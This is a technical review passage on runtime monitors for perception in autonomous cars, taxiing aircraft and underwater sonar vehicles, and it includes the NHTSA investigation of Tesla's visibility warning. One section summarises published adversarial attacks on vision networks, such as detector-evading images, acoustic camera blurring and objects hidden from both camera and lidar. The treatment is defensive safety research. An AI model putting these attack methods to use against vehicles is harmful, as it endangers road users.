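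Light fog and real rain were harder to detect. Keser and colleagues also report the FPR95, which they define as the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images through. For the leading monitor, it was zero in dense synthetic fog but 0.36 in light fog. It was also zero in synthetic rain, with drops on the lens, but 0.35 on photographs of real rainy streets. The best CLIP network had an FPR95 of 0.22 on the same photographs. The braking car's simulated rain gets heavier gradually, so an early warning would be most useful in the light conditions that these monitors tend to miss.

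At this threshold, 5% of familiar images also trigger an alarm, or 60 false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. A car would still need a method like the cumulative sum to combine these scores over time. The top figures are probably a little optimistic, because Keser and colleagues selected the best versions of each network by their test results.

The density score was also tested as a predictor of errors, using street scenes from India. The monitor could separate these scenes from the German ones perfectly, so a vehicle in India that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. The density was still useful for ranking the Indian images. A network's segmentation score was 43.6 on all of them and 49.4 on the quarter with the highest density, a modest gain of 5.8 points for discarding three quarters of the images.

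### Obstacles, missed objects and robots

A single score for a whole image doesn't show which part of the road a car should avoid, so pixel-level detectors try to outline the unfamiliar object. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews their results on two collections of road obstacles. Recent detectors use pretrained networks without further training. One such method, in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), had an FPR95 of 69% on ADE-OoD, a varied set of scenes. Researchers usually define FPR95 for pixels as the share of familiar pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so at that threshold the method would flag most of an ordinary image.

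Limiting the search to the road helps a monitor recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026), pixel scores from SAM 2 were too unreliable on their own, but improved greatly when the method restricted the network to the area likely to be road.

Monitors can also learn to predict the component's errors directly. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to identify frames in the nuScenes driving data in which a lidar detector missed a road user in the corridor ahead. The detector missed at least one in 15% of 6,019 test frames. Using the detector's own confidence as the warning signal gave an AUROC of 0.44, worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, which raises the highest confidence in the frame. A nearest-neighbour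 score on the detector's internal features had an AUROC of 0.62.

A monitor trained on labelled mistakes reached 0.69 from single frames and only slightly more, 0.70, from four consecutive frames. To catch 80% of the frames with a missed object, it would also flag half of the frames without one. Only about 22% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it raised alarms at random. These results are far weaker than those for fog and inserted objects, even though a missed road user matters more to a driver than an unusual image.

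A detector can also use a robot's measurements of its own motion. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) combines the error in forecasting the robot's next measurements with a reconstruction error and an uncertainty estimate. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.98 on an autonomous vessel and 0.96 on a mobile robot, and did better than the forecast error alone.

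The best detector also depends on the fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple simulated landing task. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. Scoring the density of the lander's states worked best for a stuck actuator. For a change in the physics, a learned model of how the lander moves worked best, though with some added delay in detection.

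## How can a vehicle tell that its camera is impaired or deceived?

Mud on part of the lens, direct sunlight, or fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres can obscure a vehicle camera's view of the road. The camera still sends images at the usual rate, and the network still computes an output from each one. A monitor can detect the problem by examining the image itself or by comparing it with earlier images or another sensor's readings.

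### How impairments change an image

Fog weakens the light that reaches the camera from an object and adds scattered daylight. Let $J$ be the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $d$ the distance to the object. A standard model gives the recorded brightness as

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $\beta$ is larger in thicker fog. The contrast between a car and its background shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 100 metres, a car keeps 55% of its contrast at 20 metres, 22% at 50 metres and 5% at 100 metres.

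Fog hides distant objects first, and a fast car needs to see those early. The nearby road fills much of the image and still looks normal, so an average over the whole image may barely change.

In darkness, fewer photons reach each pixel, and the count varies randomly by about its square root, so the noise is 1% of the signal with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Like poor focus, this blur spreads each point of the scene over several pixels and softens edges.

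Glare drives the pixels that face the sun to their maximum value, where they can't record any further detail. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and adds haze to the rest of the image. Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it usually appears as a soft dark or milky patch. The patch stays in the same place while the scene moves.

### Four ways to detect them

The monitors that need the least computation calculate a few statistics from the image, such as average brightness, contrast, and the share of pixels at the maximum value. Sharpness is also easy to measure. For example, a row of pixels that crosses the edge of a white line might have the values 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100. For each pixel except the two at the ends, the monitor adds the two neighbouring values and subtracts twice the pixel's own value. The results are 0, 100, −100, 0 and 0, with a variance of 4,000.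 If blur changes the row to 0, 0, 25, 50, 75, 100, 100, the results are 25, 0, 0, 0 and −25, and the variance falls to 250. The two-dimensional version of this measure is called the variance of the Laplacian.

These statistics also depend on the scene. A snow-covered road has little contrast on a clear day, and a tunnel is dark even when the camera works. A threshold strict enough to detect light fog may therefore raise a false alarm on any plain stretch of road.

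Engineers can instead train a classifier on images that people have labelled as clean, soiled or foggy. WoodScape, a 2019 dataset of fisheye images from car cameras, includes soiling detection among its tasks. Such a classifier can learn to distinguish fog from fresh snow, which simple statistics may confuse. But it is also a learned component, and it may miss ice if its training images show only mud and water drops.

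Comparing images over time works well for detecting dirt and frozen cameras. While a car is moving, the brightness of a clear pixel changes as the scenery passes, perhaps with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels over a minute. For a pixel behind thick mud, the standard deviation might be only 2. The monitor has to ignore pixels showing the car's bonnet and pause the check at red lights. To detect a frozen camera, the monitor can use the vehicle's speed. At 25 metres per second, the distance to a stationary obstacle ahead should shrink by 12.5 metres in half a second, so an estimate that doesn't change must be wrong.

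A second sensor allows a check even on a single reading. Suppose the camera network estimates a distance of 40 metres with a standard deviation of 2, while radar measures 25 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the difference in units of its own standard deviation is

$$\frac{|40-25|}{\sqrt{2^2+0.5^2}} = 7.3.$$

Values above 3 should be rare when both sensors work properly and their errors are roughly normal, so such a value means that at least one reading is probably wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one. Fog may have spoiled the camera image, or the radar may have picked up a metal sign beside the road. Image statistics can help identify the faulty reading, since a hazy image suggests that the camera's is wrong.

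The comparison is most useful if the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works well in fog. A thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light, works in the dark and isn't dazzled by headlights, but it can miss an object whose temperature matches the background.

### Why a network stays confident when it can't see

The variance a network predicts can stay small in fog, as in heavy rain, if its training images were all clear. For a completely blank image, the best output even an ideal distance network can give is the average of its training distances, say 50 metres, which the planner can't distinguish from a real measurement of 50 metres.

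Object detectors have a further problem, because they attach confidences only to the objects they report. Suppose there is a car ahead in 20% of images. The detector finds it in 99% of the clear images and 40% of the foggy ones, and it never reports a car that isn't there. If it reports nothing, the probability that there is a car ahead is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.01}{0.2\times 0.01+0.8} = 0.25\% \text{ in clear air}, \qquad \frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+0.8} = 13\% \text{ in fog}.$$

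The detector outputs an empty list in both cases. A planner that treats an empty list as an empty road would take about 50 times the risk in fog, with no low confidence score to indicate the problem. The planner needs a separate estimate of how far the camera can see.

### Dirt on the lens of a taxiing aircraft

In a study at NASA and Boeing, He, Schumann and Yu found that the effect of dirt on a camera depends heavily on where it lands (*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, 2022). Their system steers a taxiing uncrewed aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading differs from the line's direction. A simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands. They ran all the tests in the X-Plane flight simulator.

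Before the system enters service, a program called SYSAI looks for the conditions in which the system fails. After each simulation, SYSAI adds the result to a statistical model and chooses the next conditions close to the estimated boundary between success and failure. This saves time because each run down the runway takes about three minutes, so one simulator can complete only about 480 a day.

The system was fragile even with a clean lens. He and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and checked whether it stayed within a set distance of the centre line. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. The success rate at the 40-foot limit also depended strongly on the time of day and was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier in the morning, images were darker than the training images, and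 by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was visible on the runway.

He and colleagues covered part of the image with a black square to simulate dirt or an insect on the lens. In many positions, the square made no difference. It was dangerous in an area near the horizon and in another close to the front wheel, where they suspect the network detects the centre line. The dangerous areas depend on how the network was trained, so engineers would have to map them again after retraining.

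While the aircraft is moving, a conventional program without machine learning finds the blocked parts of the image. The monitor adds up the map's risk weights for those parts and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a patch of sky has a weight of 0, two patches near the horizon have weights of 0.4 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.6. An insect that covers only the sky adds nothing, while one that covers both horizon patches gives a total of 0.9, which exceeds the threshold. A monitor that reacted to any spot of that size would raise an alarm in both cases.

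A second program, R2U2, then uses rules about time to ignore brief signals and check that the obstruction persists. It also rules out other explanations, such as darkness. It combines the result with those of the other monitors and controls a switch between the network and a fallback. The fallback might be to estimate the aircraft's position from its last known position, speed and heading (dead reckoning), or to stop and contact a remote operator. This arrangement follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of unverified software in unmanned aircraft.

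The time rules reduce false alarms but delay real ones. One rule raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for about ten seconds. At 5 metres per second, the highest taxi speed the rules allow, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the line would drift 8.7 metres sideways in that time, over two thirds of the 40-foot limit.

The study by He and colleagues is good evidence that the position of the dirt matters, but not that the obstruction monitor works, because they report no detection or false alarm rate for it. A solid black square is also easier to find than real dirt, which is blurred and often lets some light through.

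In a follow-up, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), He and Schumann added a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The original network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain places. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when it finds dirt in one of those places, and uses the fallback only if neither network is adequate. A rule limits how often it can switch back and forth.

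The 2024 version also limits the image's brightness and fuzziness, and requires that the network's outputs neither stay constant for long nor jump about. The rule against constant outputs could catch a frozen camera. Other rules are weaker because they rely on the estimates they are supposed to check. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and keeps pointing further right, but the camera network estimates both position and heading. If dirt makes the network report that the aircraft is centred, the aircraft could leave the runway without triggering the alarm. The time-of-day rule allows operation from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., although He and Schumann found that performance drops after 2 p.m.

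### Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, concerns its monitor for impaired cameras. FSD steers and brakes the car, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras. As part of that change, Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

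The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as often the last stage before a recall.

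The alleged defect is that Tesla's FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and plans to examine six more recent incidents. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

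NHTSA presents these findings as grounds for concern, but it has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect or that an earlier warning would have prevented any particular crash. The monitor's failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes, because the number of times it worked is unknown. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

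Tesla's side of the case is known publicly mainly through NHTSA's summaries. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that at least one of Tesla's answers has no public version. Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the November 2023 fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The update would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

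Tesla said in April 2025 that its new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If the method uses raw sensor readings, it might recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. But if fog or dust blocked the light from the car ahead, the method couldn't recover it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests, several of them for the figures an outsider would need to judge the monitor. For two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA asks for the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the alarm threshold, and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. It also asks for Tesla's monthly mileage with FSD, which would help to turn crash counts into rates.

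NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how soon after the alert it disengages. Suppose recognition takes one second, the alert takes another half second, and the driver needs two seconds to start braking. At 100 km/h, the car travels 97 metres in that time, almost the full visibility distance in the earlier fog example.

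The alert itself has also changed. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why. One possible reason for muting such an alert is that most alerts from even a fairly accurate monitor can be false. If one minute of driving in 1,000 has seriously impaired visibility, and a monitor flags 95% of those minutes and 1% of the others, the share of alerts that are correct is

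$$\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999} = 9\%.$$

Ten out of eleven alerts would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore loud alerts. But a quieter alert is easier to miss when it is correct. NHTSA has asked about a similar trade-off in braking: whether changes that reduced needless slowdowns in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards.

The letter also quotes public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the view disappears, even if the monitor raises an alert.

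Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about photon-counting, the individual crashes and needless braking. The questions about the monitor's error counts and the muted alert were still due on the original date. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, mentions no step beyond the engineering analysis. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

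### Inputs designed to deceive

An attacker can design an input to exploit the weaknesses of a particular network, whereas the way fog and mud degrade an image doesn't depend on the network. The changes in an adversarial image can be too small for a person to notice and still deceive the network, because their effects add up. If 10,000 pixels change at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 100 times the effect of one pixel. If every change pushes the output in the same direction, the total is 10,000 times that effect. Random noise almost never pushes the output so consistently, so a network that handles noisy night images well may still be easy to deceive.

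An attacker who alters an image can manipulate a network's confidence as well as its answer. Softmax depends only on the logits, so an altered image that raises the logit of a wrong class far enough gives that class a score near 1. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that leaves every answer unchanged but makes networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The attack also worked on deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Under such an attack, a car that slowed down only when its confidence was low would tend to slow down when the network was right instead of when it was wrong, and an engineer who checked only the network's accuracy would not notice the problem.

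A monitor can catch many altered images if the attacker doesn't know about it. The painted lines in Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation are an example, since they were designed to fool only the steering network. An attacker who knows about the monitor can look for an input that deceives the network and also gets a normal score from the monitor.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors with attacks designed to evade them, and evaded all ten. A detector based on Monte Carlo dropout was the hardest to evade and required larger changes to the images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more defences, even though the designers had already tried to test them against informed attackers. Most of this work used small photographs and gave the attacker exact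 control over every pixel, which is much harder to achieve on a moving car. Still, a monitor's high detection rate against attacks that ignore it is poor evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

Conformal guarantees don't cover an attacker's image, because it is not exchangeable with the calibration images. Some defences do come with a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common class. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

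$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is 0.32.

This protected region is small. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, which exceeds the limit. A change of size 0.32 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels alters each pixel by less than one of the usual 256 grey levels. The guarantee therefore covers faint alterations but not a sticker or a painted line. It also holds only with high probability, because the two probabilities have to be estimated from samples. The original experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image for this, far too many for a car that receives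 20 images a second.

### Interference with the sensor itself

An attacker can also interfere with the measurement before any software receives it. Crude interference, such as bright light aimed at a camera, leaves many pixels at their maximum value, so the same statistics that detect glare should detect it. The monitor can then raise an alarm, though the image remains unusable.

Other interference looks more like an ordinary image fault. Some cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture, and Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Poltergeist* that sound can disturb these sensors and blur the image. The blur can make a detector miss objects, misclassify them, or report objects that don't exist. A sharpness check would probably detect strong blur, but it couldn't distinguish an attack from a rough road. The difference may not matter much for the car's immediate response, since the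 image is unreliable either way. It matters more for choosing a backup, because an attacker who has disturbed one camera may be able to disturb another of the same kind.

Comparing the camera with a different type of sensor makes an attack harder, but the comparison fails if one object deceives both. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes solid objects designed to go undetected by driving software that combines camera and lidar data. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests. A monitor that only compared the two networks' lists of objects would have found no disagreement, because the object was missing from both. But because the lidar's laser pulses still bounced off the object, a simpler check for any solid surface in the car's path, without a neural network to identify it, might have raised an alarm.

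## What changes when the sensor is a sonar?

Water absorbs light and blocks the radio waves that radar and GPS need, so most underwater vehicles rely on sound. An active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after $t$ seconds and sound travels at speed $c$, the distance to the object is

$$r = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so an echo that returns after 40 milliseconds comes from 30 metres away. If warmer water raises the speed by 2%, the true distance is 30.6 metres. Software that assumes a fixed speed makes this error on every reading, and averaging doesn't remove it.

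### Forward-looking and side-scan sonar

A multi-beam forward-looking sonar covers a wide fan of water ahead of the vehicle. For each echo it measures the range $R$ and the bearing $\theta$, which is the angle to the left or right. It doesn't measure the elevation $\phi$, the angle up or down. The position of the object is

$$(X, Y, Z) = R\,(\cos\phi\cos\theta,\; \cos\phi\sin\theta,\; \sin\phi),$$

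so without $\phi$ its height is unknown. If the beam extends 10 degrees above and below the horizontal, an echo from 30 metres could come from a boat's hull 5.2 metres above the sonar or a rock 5.2 metres below it. Both would appear in the same pixel.

A side-scan sonar points to the left and right of the vehicle. Its beam is tall but only about 0.1 degrees wide, so each pulse records a thin strip of seabed. Each strip becomes one row of the image, and the next pulse adds another row as the vehicle moves. The image has a gap directly below the vehicle.

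The sonar measures the slanting distance $r$ to the seabed. On a flat seabed, with the vehicle at altitude $h$, the horizontal distance is $\sqrt{r^2-h^2}$. At an altitude of 10 metres, a pipe at a slanting distance of 12.5 metres is therefore 7.5 metres to the side. If the altitude reading is 2 metres too high, the vehicle calculates 3.5 metres instead, even when the pipe detector is perfectly accurate.

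### Where the errors come from

Speckle gives sonar images their grainy look. Each pixel combines echoes from many small irregularities, such as pebbles and ripples, and the echoes reinforce or cancel each other more or less at random. On uniform sand, the standard deviation of the echo's intensity can be as large as its mean. Averaging four independent views halves the standard deviation, but a second pulse from exactly the same position produces nearly the same pattern.

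Sound can also reach the sonar by more than one path. Suppose the vehicle and a pier piling 20 metres away are both 5 metres below the surface. Sound that travels straight to the piling and bounces off the surface on the way back covers 42.4 metres instead of 40, so a second, fainter piling appears 1.2 metres behind the real one.

An object that blocks the sound leaves an acoustic shadow, an area with no echoes. The shadow often reveals more about the object's shape than the echo does, but its length depends on the vehicle's altitude. If a pipe rises 0.5 metres above the seabed and lies 20 metres to the vehicle's side, its shadow is 2.2 metres long when the vehicle is 5 metres above the seabed and 1.1 metres long when the vehicle is at 10 metres.

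Turns distort side-scan images because the strips of seabed recorded by successive pulses are no longer parallel. With a range of 50 metres, the sonar can send a pulse about every 0.067 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle moves 10 centimetres between pulses. If it also turns at 3 degrees per second, the far end of the beam swings 17 centimetres in that time. On the outside of the turn, the far ends of the strips are 27 centimetres apart and leave gaps. On the inside, the far end of the beam moves backwards and records the same seabed again.

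Speckle and background noise are aleatoric because more training data cannot recover the detail they obscure. The missing elevation in a single image is also aleatoric, although a second sonar mounted at a right angle can measure it. Training cannot recover what lies in an acoustic shadow either. False echoes and distortion from turns are partly epistemic, because a network might learn to recognise them from enough examples, or software might correct for the turn using the vehicle's recorded motion.

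*Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) also describes a sensor failure that would be hard to mistake for noise. During a storm, waves lifted a surface vehicle's side-scan sonar out of the water, leaving black lines across the image, and the network failed to detect a wall.

### Few labelled images

Epistemic uncertainty tends to be large for sonar networks because labelled sonar images are scarce. Collecting them requires a vehicle, often a ship, and someone who can interpret the images. *The Marine Debris Forward-Looking Sonar Datasets* (2025) describes collections of thousands of images, compared with millions for ordinary computer vision. SubPipe, the largest public side-scan dataset for object detection that Aubard and colleagues list, has 10,030 images, all for detecting pipelines.

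Even these counts overstate the variety. One dataset of underwater walls has 7,904 images, but 6,243 of them come from a single recording of just under seven minutes. As with frames from a car's camera, neighbouring images show almost the same scene.

Álvarez Tuñón and colleagues, who created SubPipe, found that their pipeline detector had an average precision of 98% on its training data but only 15% on data collected on another date and at another altitude. Some of the drop is probably ordinary overfitting, but a change of conditions can also alter how a pipe looks. Aubard and colleagues compare two images from the same location, taken with the same sonar at the same frequency, in which the pipe and its shadow have different sizes. A monitor calibrated on one survey could therefore be badly wrong on the next survey of the same pipe.

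Simulators can produce unlimited labelled images, but these usually show ideal conditions. Engineers often have to add noise to make them resemble real sonar images, and a network can then learn noise that differs from real sonar noise.

### Rejecting doubtful objects in a marina

In *Predictive 3D Sonar Mapping of Underwater Environments via Object-specific Bayesian Inference*, McConnell and Englot (2021) used Monte Carlo dropout to decide which objects a mapping system could safely use. Their vehicle, a small underwater robot called the BlueROV2, had two forward-looking sonars mounted at right angles, so each measured the angle that the other lacked. Each sonar covers 130 degrees, but their views overlap in an area only 20 degrees wide, so most echoes still have no elevation.

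The system fills in missing heights by recognising recurring objects, such as pier pilings. It groups neighbouring echoes into objects, and a small network then classifies each one. If Monte Carlo dropout indicates that the classification is too uncertain, the system labels the object "unknown class" and doesn't estimate its height.

For each known class, the software keeps a probability distribution of the height $Z$ at every range and bearing within the object. Whenever both sonars detect an object of that class, Bayes' rule updates the distribution:

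$$P(Z \mid R,\theta) = \frac{P(R,\theta \mid Z)\,P(Z)}{P(R,\theta)}.$$

When only one sonar detects a piling, the software aligns it with the pilings measured so far and adds the most probable heights to the map. An object misclassified as a piling, such as a boat, would appear on the map as one. If both sonars detected it, its measurements would also distort the stored shape that the software uses for every later piling.

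McConnell and Englot measured coverage by dividing the map into 10-centimetre cubes and counting those that contained at least one point. "Spacing" in the table is the distance the vehicle travelled between the images used for the map.

| Test | Spacing | Cubes, both sonars only | Cubes, with predicted heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated marina | 4 m | 2,939 | 60,091 |
| Simulated marina | 2 m | 3,549 | 68,422 |
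| Real pier | 4 m | 2,040 | 20,766 |
| Real pier | 2 m | 4,147 | 38,143 |
| Real waterfront | 4 m | 2,819 | 13,135 |
| Real waterfront | 2 m | 5,891 | 32,131 |

In the simulation, the extra points were about as accurate as those measured by both sonars, although the software received the vehicle's exact position. The real tests were in a marina on New York's East River, with poor visibility and currents of up to 2 knots. A person steered the vehicle, and the software built the map afterwards from the recorded data. McConnell and Englot had no accurate map of the marina, so the real results show greater coverage but not whether the added points were in the right place, and a misclassified object would also have increased the number of points.

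The paper doesn't report how many objects the network rejected or how the map would have looked without dropout. The experiment shows that a mapping system can use uncertainty to leave out doubtful objects, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from leaving them out.

### Estimating the depth of the seabed

Xie, Bore and Folkesson (2022), in *High-Resolution Bathymetric Reconstruction From Sidescan Sonar With Deep Neural Networks*, measured more directly what an uncertainty estimate contributes. A side-scan image contains indirect information about the slope of the seabed, because the strength of an echo depends partly on the angle at which the sound hits the bottom. Their network combines the image with a few depth measurements taken directly below the sonar. For each pixel, it estimates the height of the seabed $\mu$ and an uncertainty $b$. If the true height is $y$, the training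 loss is

$$L = \frac{|y-\mu|}{b} + \log b,$$

apart from a constant. This resembles the loss for networks that predict their own variance, but it uses a Laplace distribution in place of a normal one. The loss grows with the error rather than its square, so a few badly misjudged boulders have less influence on training.

A ship passes over most parts of the seabed more than once, so the map has to combine several estimates. Xie and colleagues first discarded estimates with extreme uncertainty and then weighted the others by $1/b$:

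$$\hat z = \frac{\sum_i z_i/b_i}{\sum_i 1/b_i}.$$

Suppose three passes give depths of 12.0, 12.2 and 13.0 metres, with uncertainties of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5. The weights are 20, 20 and 2, and the combined depth is 12.14 metres. A plain average would be 12.4 metres.

They trained the network on 45 survey lines and tested it on six others at right angles to them. The average error, measured against an accurate map from a multi-beam sonar, was 0.071 metres with plain averaging and 0.059 metres with the uncertainty estimates, a reduction of 17%. The improvement was greatest where the predicted uncertainty was high, such as on a hill covered in boulders.

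The direct depth measurements mattered far more. Without them, the error rose from 0.059 to 0.734 metres. In a second, flatter area that the network had never trained on, it rose from 0.043 to 0.200 metres.

This dependence could be dangerous, because the network may predict low uncertainty where a faulty depth sensor has caused an error. When a depth measurement was wrong, the network produced a seabed with roughly the right shape at the wrong depth. The predicted uncertainty was low wherever a depth measurement was available, and Xie and colleagues don't report whether it rose when the measurement was wrong.

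They also report no calibration error, so a planner couldn't turn $b$ into a reliable safety margin. The data came from a survey ship with high-precision satellite positioning. An underwater vehicle has to estimate its position between surfacings, which would add errors that the network's uncertainty doesn't cover.

### Other studies of sonar networks

In their review, Aubard and colleagues found only ten papers on how sonar networks handle attacks (four papers), unfamiliar inputs (four) and uncertainty (two), and none that mathematically verifies a sonar network's behaviour. Their list omits the two studies above, so the true number is higher, but still small compared with the research on cameras. All ten papers concern classifying images or detecting objects, but the pipeline vehicle also needs to know how far to trust an estimated distance and heading.

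Both papers on uncertainty use forward-looking sonar. Tarling and colleagues (2022) trained a fish detector that accounts for the noise in each image and reports the uncertainty of its predictions. Fuchs and colleagues (2022) generated artificial sonar images and used uncertainty to judge whether they were good enough to prepare a network for real ones.

Cook and colleagues (2020) tested a detector for unfamiliar inputs that uses the information a network discards. A layer with more inputs than outputs must discard some of what it receives, and the detector scores each input by how much of it is discarded. This score should be low for familiar images. They report that the detector recognised unknown objects in sonar data better than two general-purpose detectors. Jiao and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers on sonar images that included classes missing from the training data. The other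 two papers on unfamiliar inputs are less relevant to a monitor because they mainly try to make classifiers more accurate on rare or changed inputs.

The papers on attacks mostly use them to improve training. Aubard's group, for example, searched for disturbances similar to the black lines from the storm that made a wall detector fail, then retrained the detector on them. Its robustness improved by at most 1.85%. Ma and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on deliberately harmful noise and report an 8.9% gain in average precision. Neither result shows that a monitor could recognise an attack while the vehicle is moving.

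Sonar researchers also have no common test set, so they can't rank methods the way camera researchers do on Cityscapes. Two groups may use different sonars, frequencies and seabeds, so a difference in their results may have little to do with their methods. Ruchkin and colleagues measured calibration for their pipeline-following vehicle, but only in simulation.

*How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* (2026) uses repeated views of the same seabed to measure the reliability of the features that pretrained networks extract from sonar images. This matters for monitors that compare features, because an ordinary patch of sand could trigger an alarm if its features changed from one pass to the next.

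### A simulated vehicle that responds to alarms

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete underwater vehicle whose software changes its behaviour when a monitor raises an alarm. The work is part of the Assured Autonomy programme and uses a simulated BlueROV2 with six thrusters, four for horizontal movement and two for vertical. The vehicle can follow a pipeline or a list of waypoints, and has three main learned components.

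| Learned component | Input | Monitor | Response when the monitor distrusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe detector | Side-scan images | Compares new images with the training data | Slow down, then stop estimating the pipe's position |
| Noise filter for obstacle distances | Readings from a forward-pointing sonar | None described | None described |
| Thruster fault detector | Commands, thruster speeds and change of heading | Conformal p-values | Ignore the diagnosis |

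The vehicle responds to unfamiliar side-scan images in two stages. When the monitor's score starts to rise, the vehicle slows to its minimum forward speed. If the score keeps rising, the software stops using the images to estimate the pipe's position. Once the score returns to normal, the software resumes using the images and the vehicle speeds up again.

If the vehicle loses the pipe for 120 seconds, a separate rule makes it circle until it finds the pipe again. Stojcsics and colleagues chose this long delay because some sections of pipe are buried, and a shorter delay would cause false alarms. A vehicle moving at half a metre per second would travel 60 metres in that time. Other rules send the vehicle to the surface if the battery runs low or a sensor fails.

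However, all the measured results concern the thrusters. The missions followed waypoints instead of a pipe, so they didn't test the side-scan monitor or the two-stage response.

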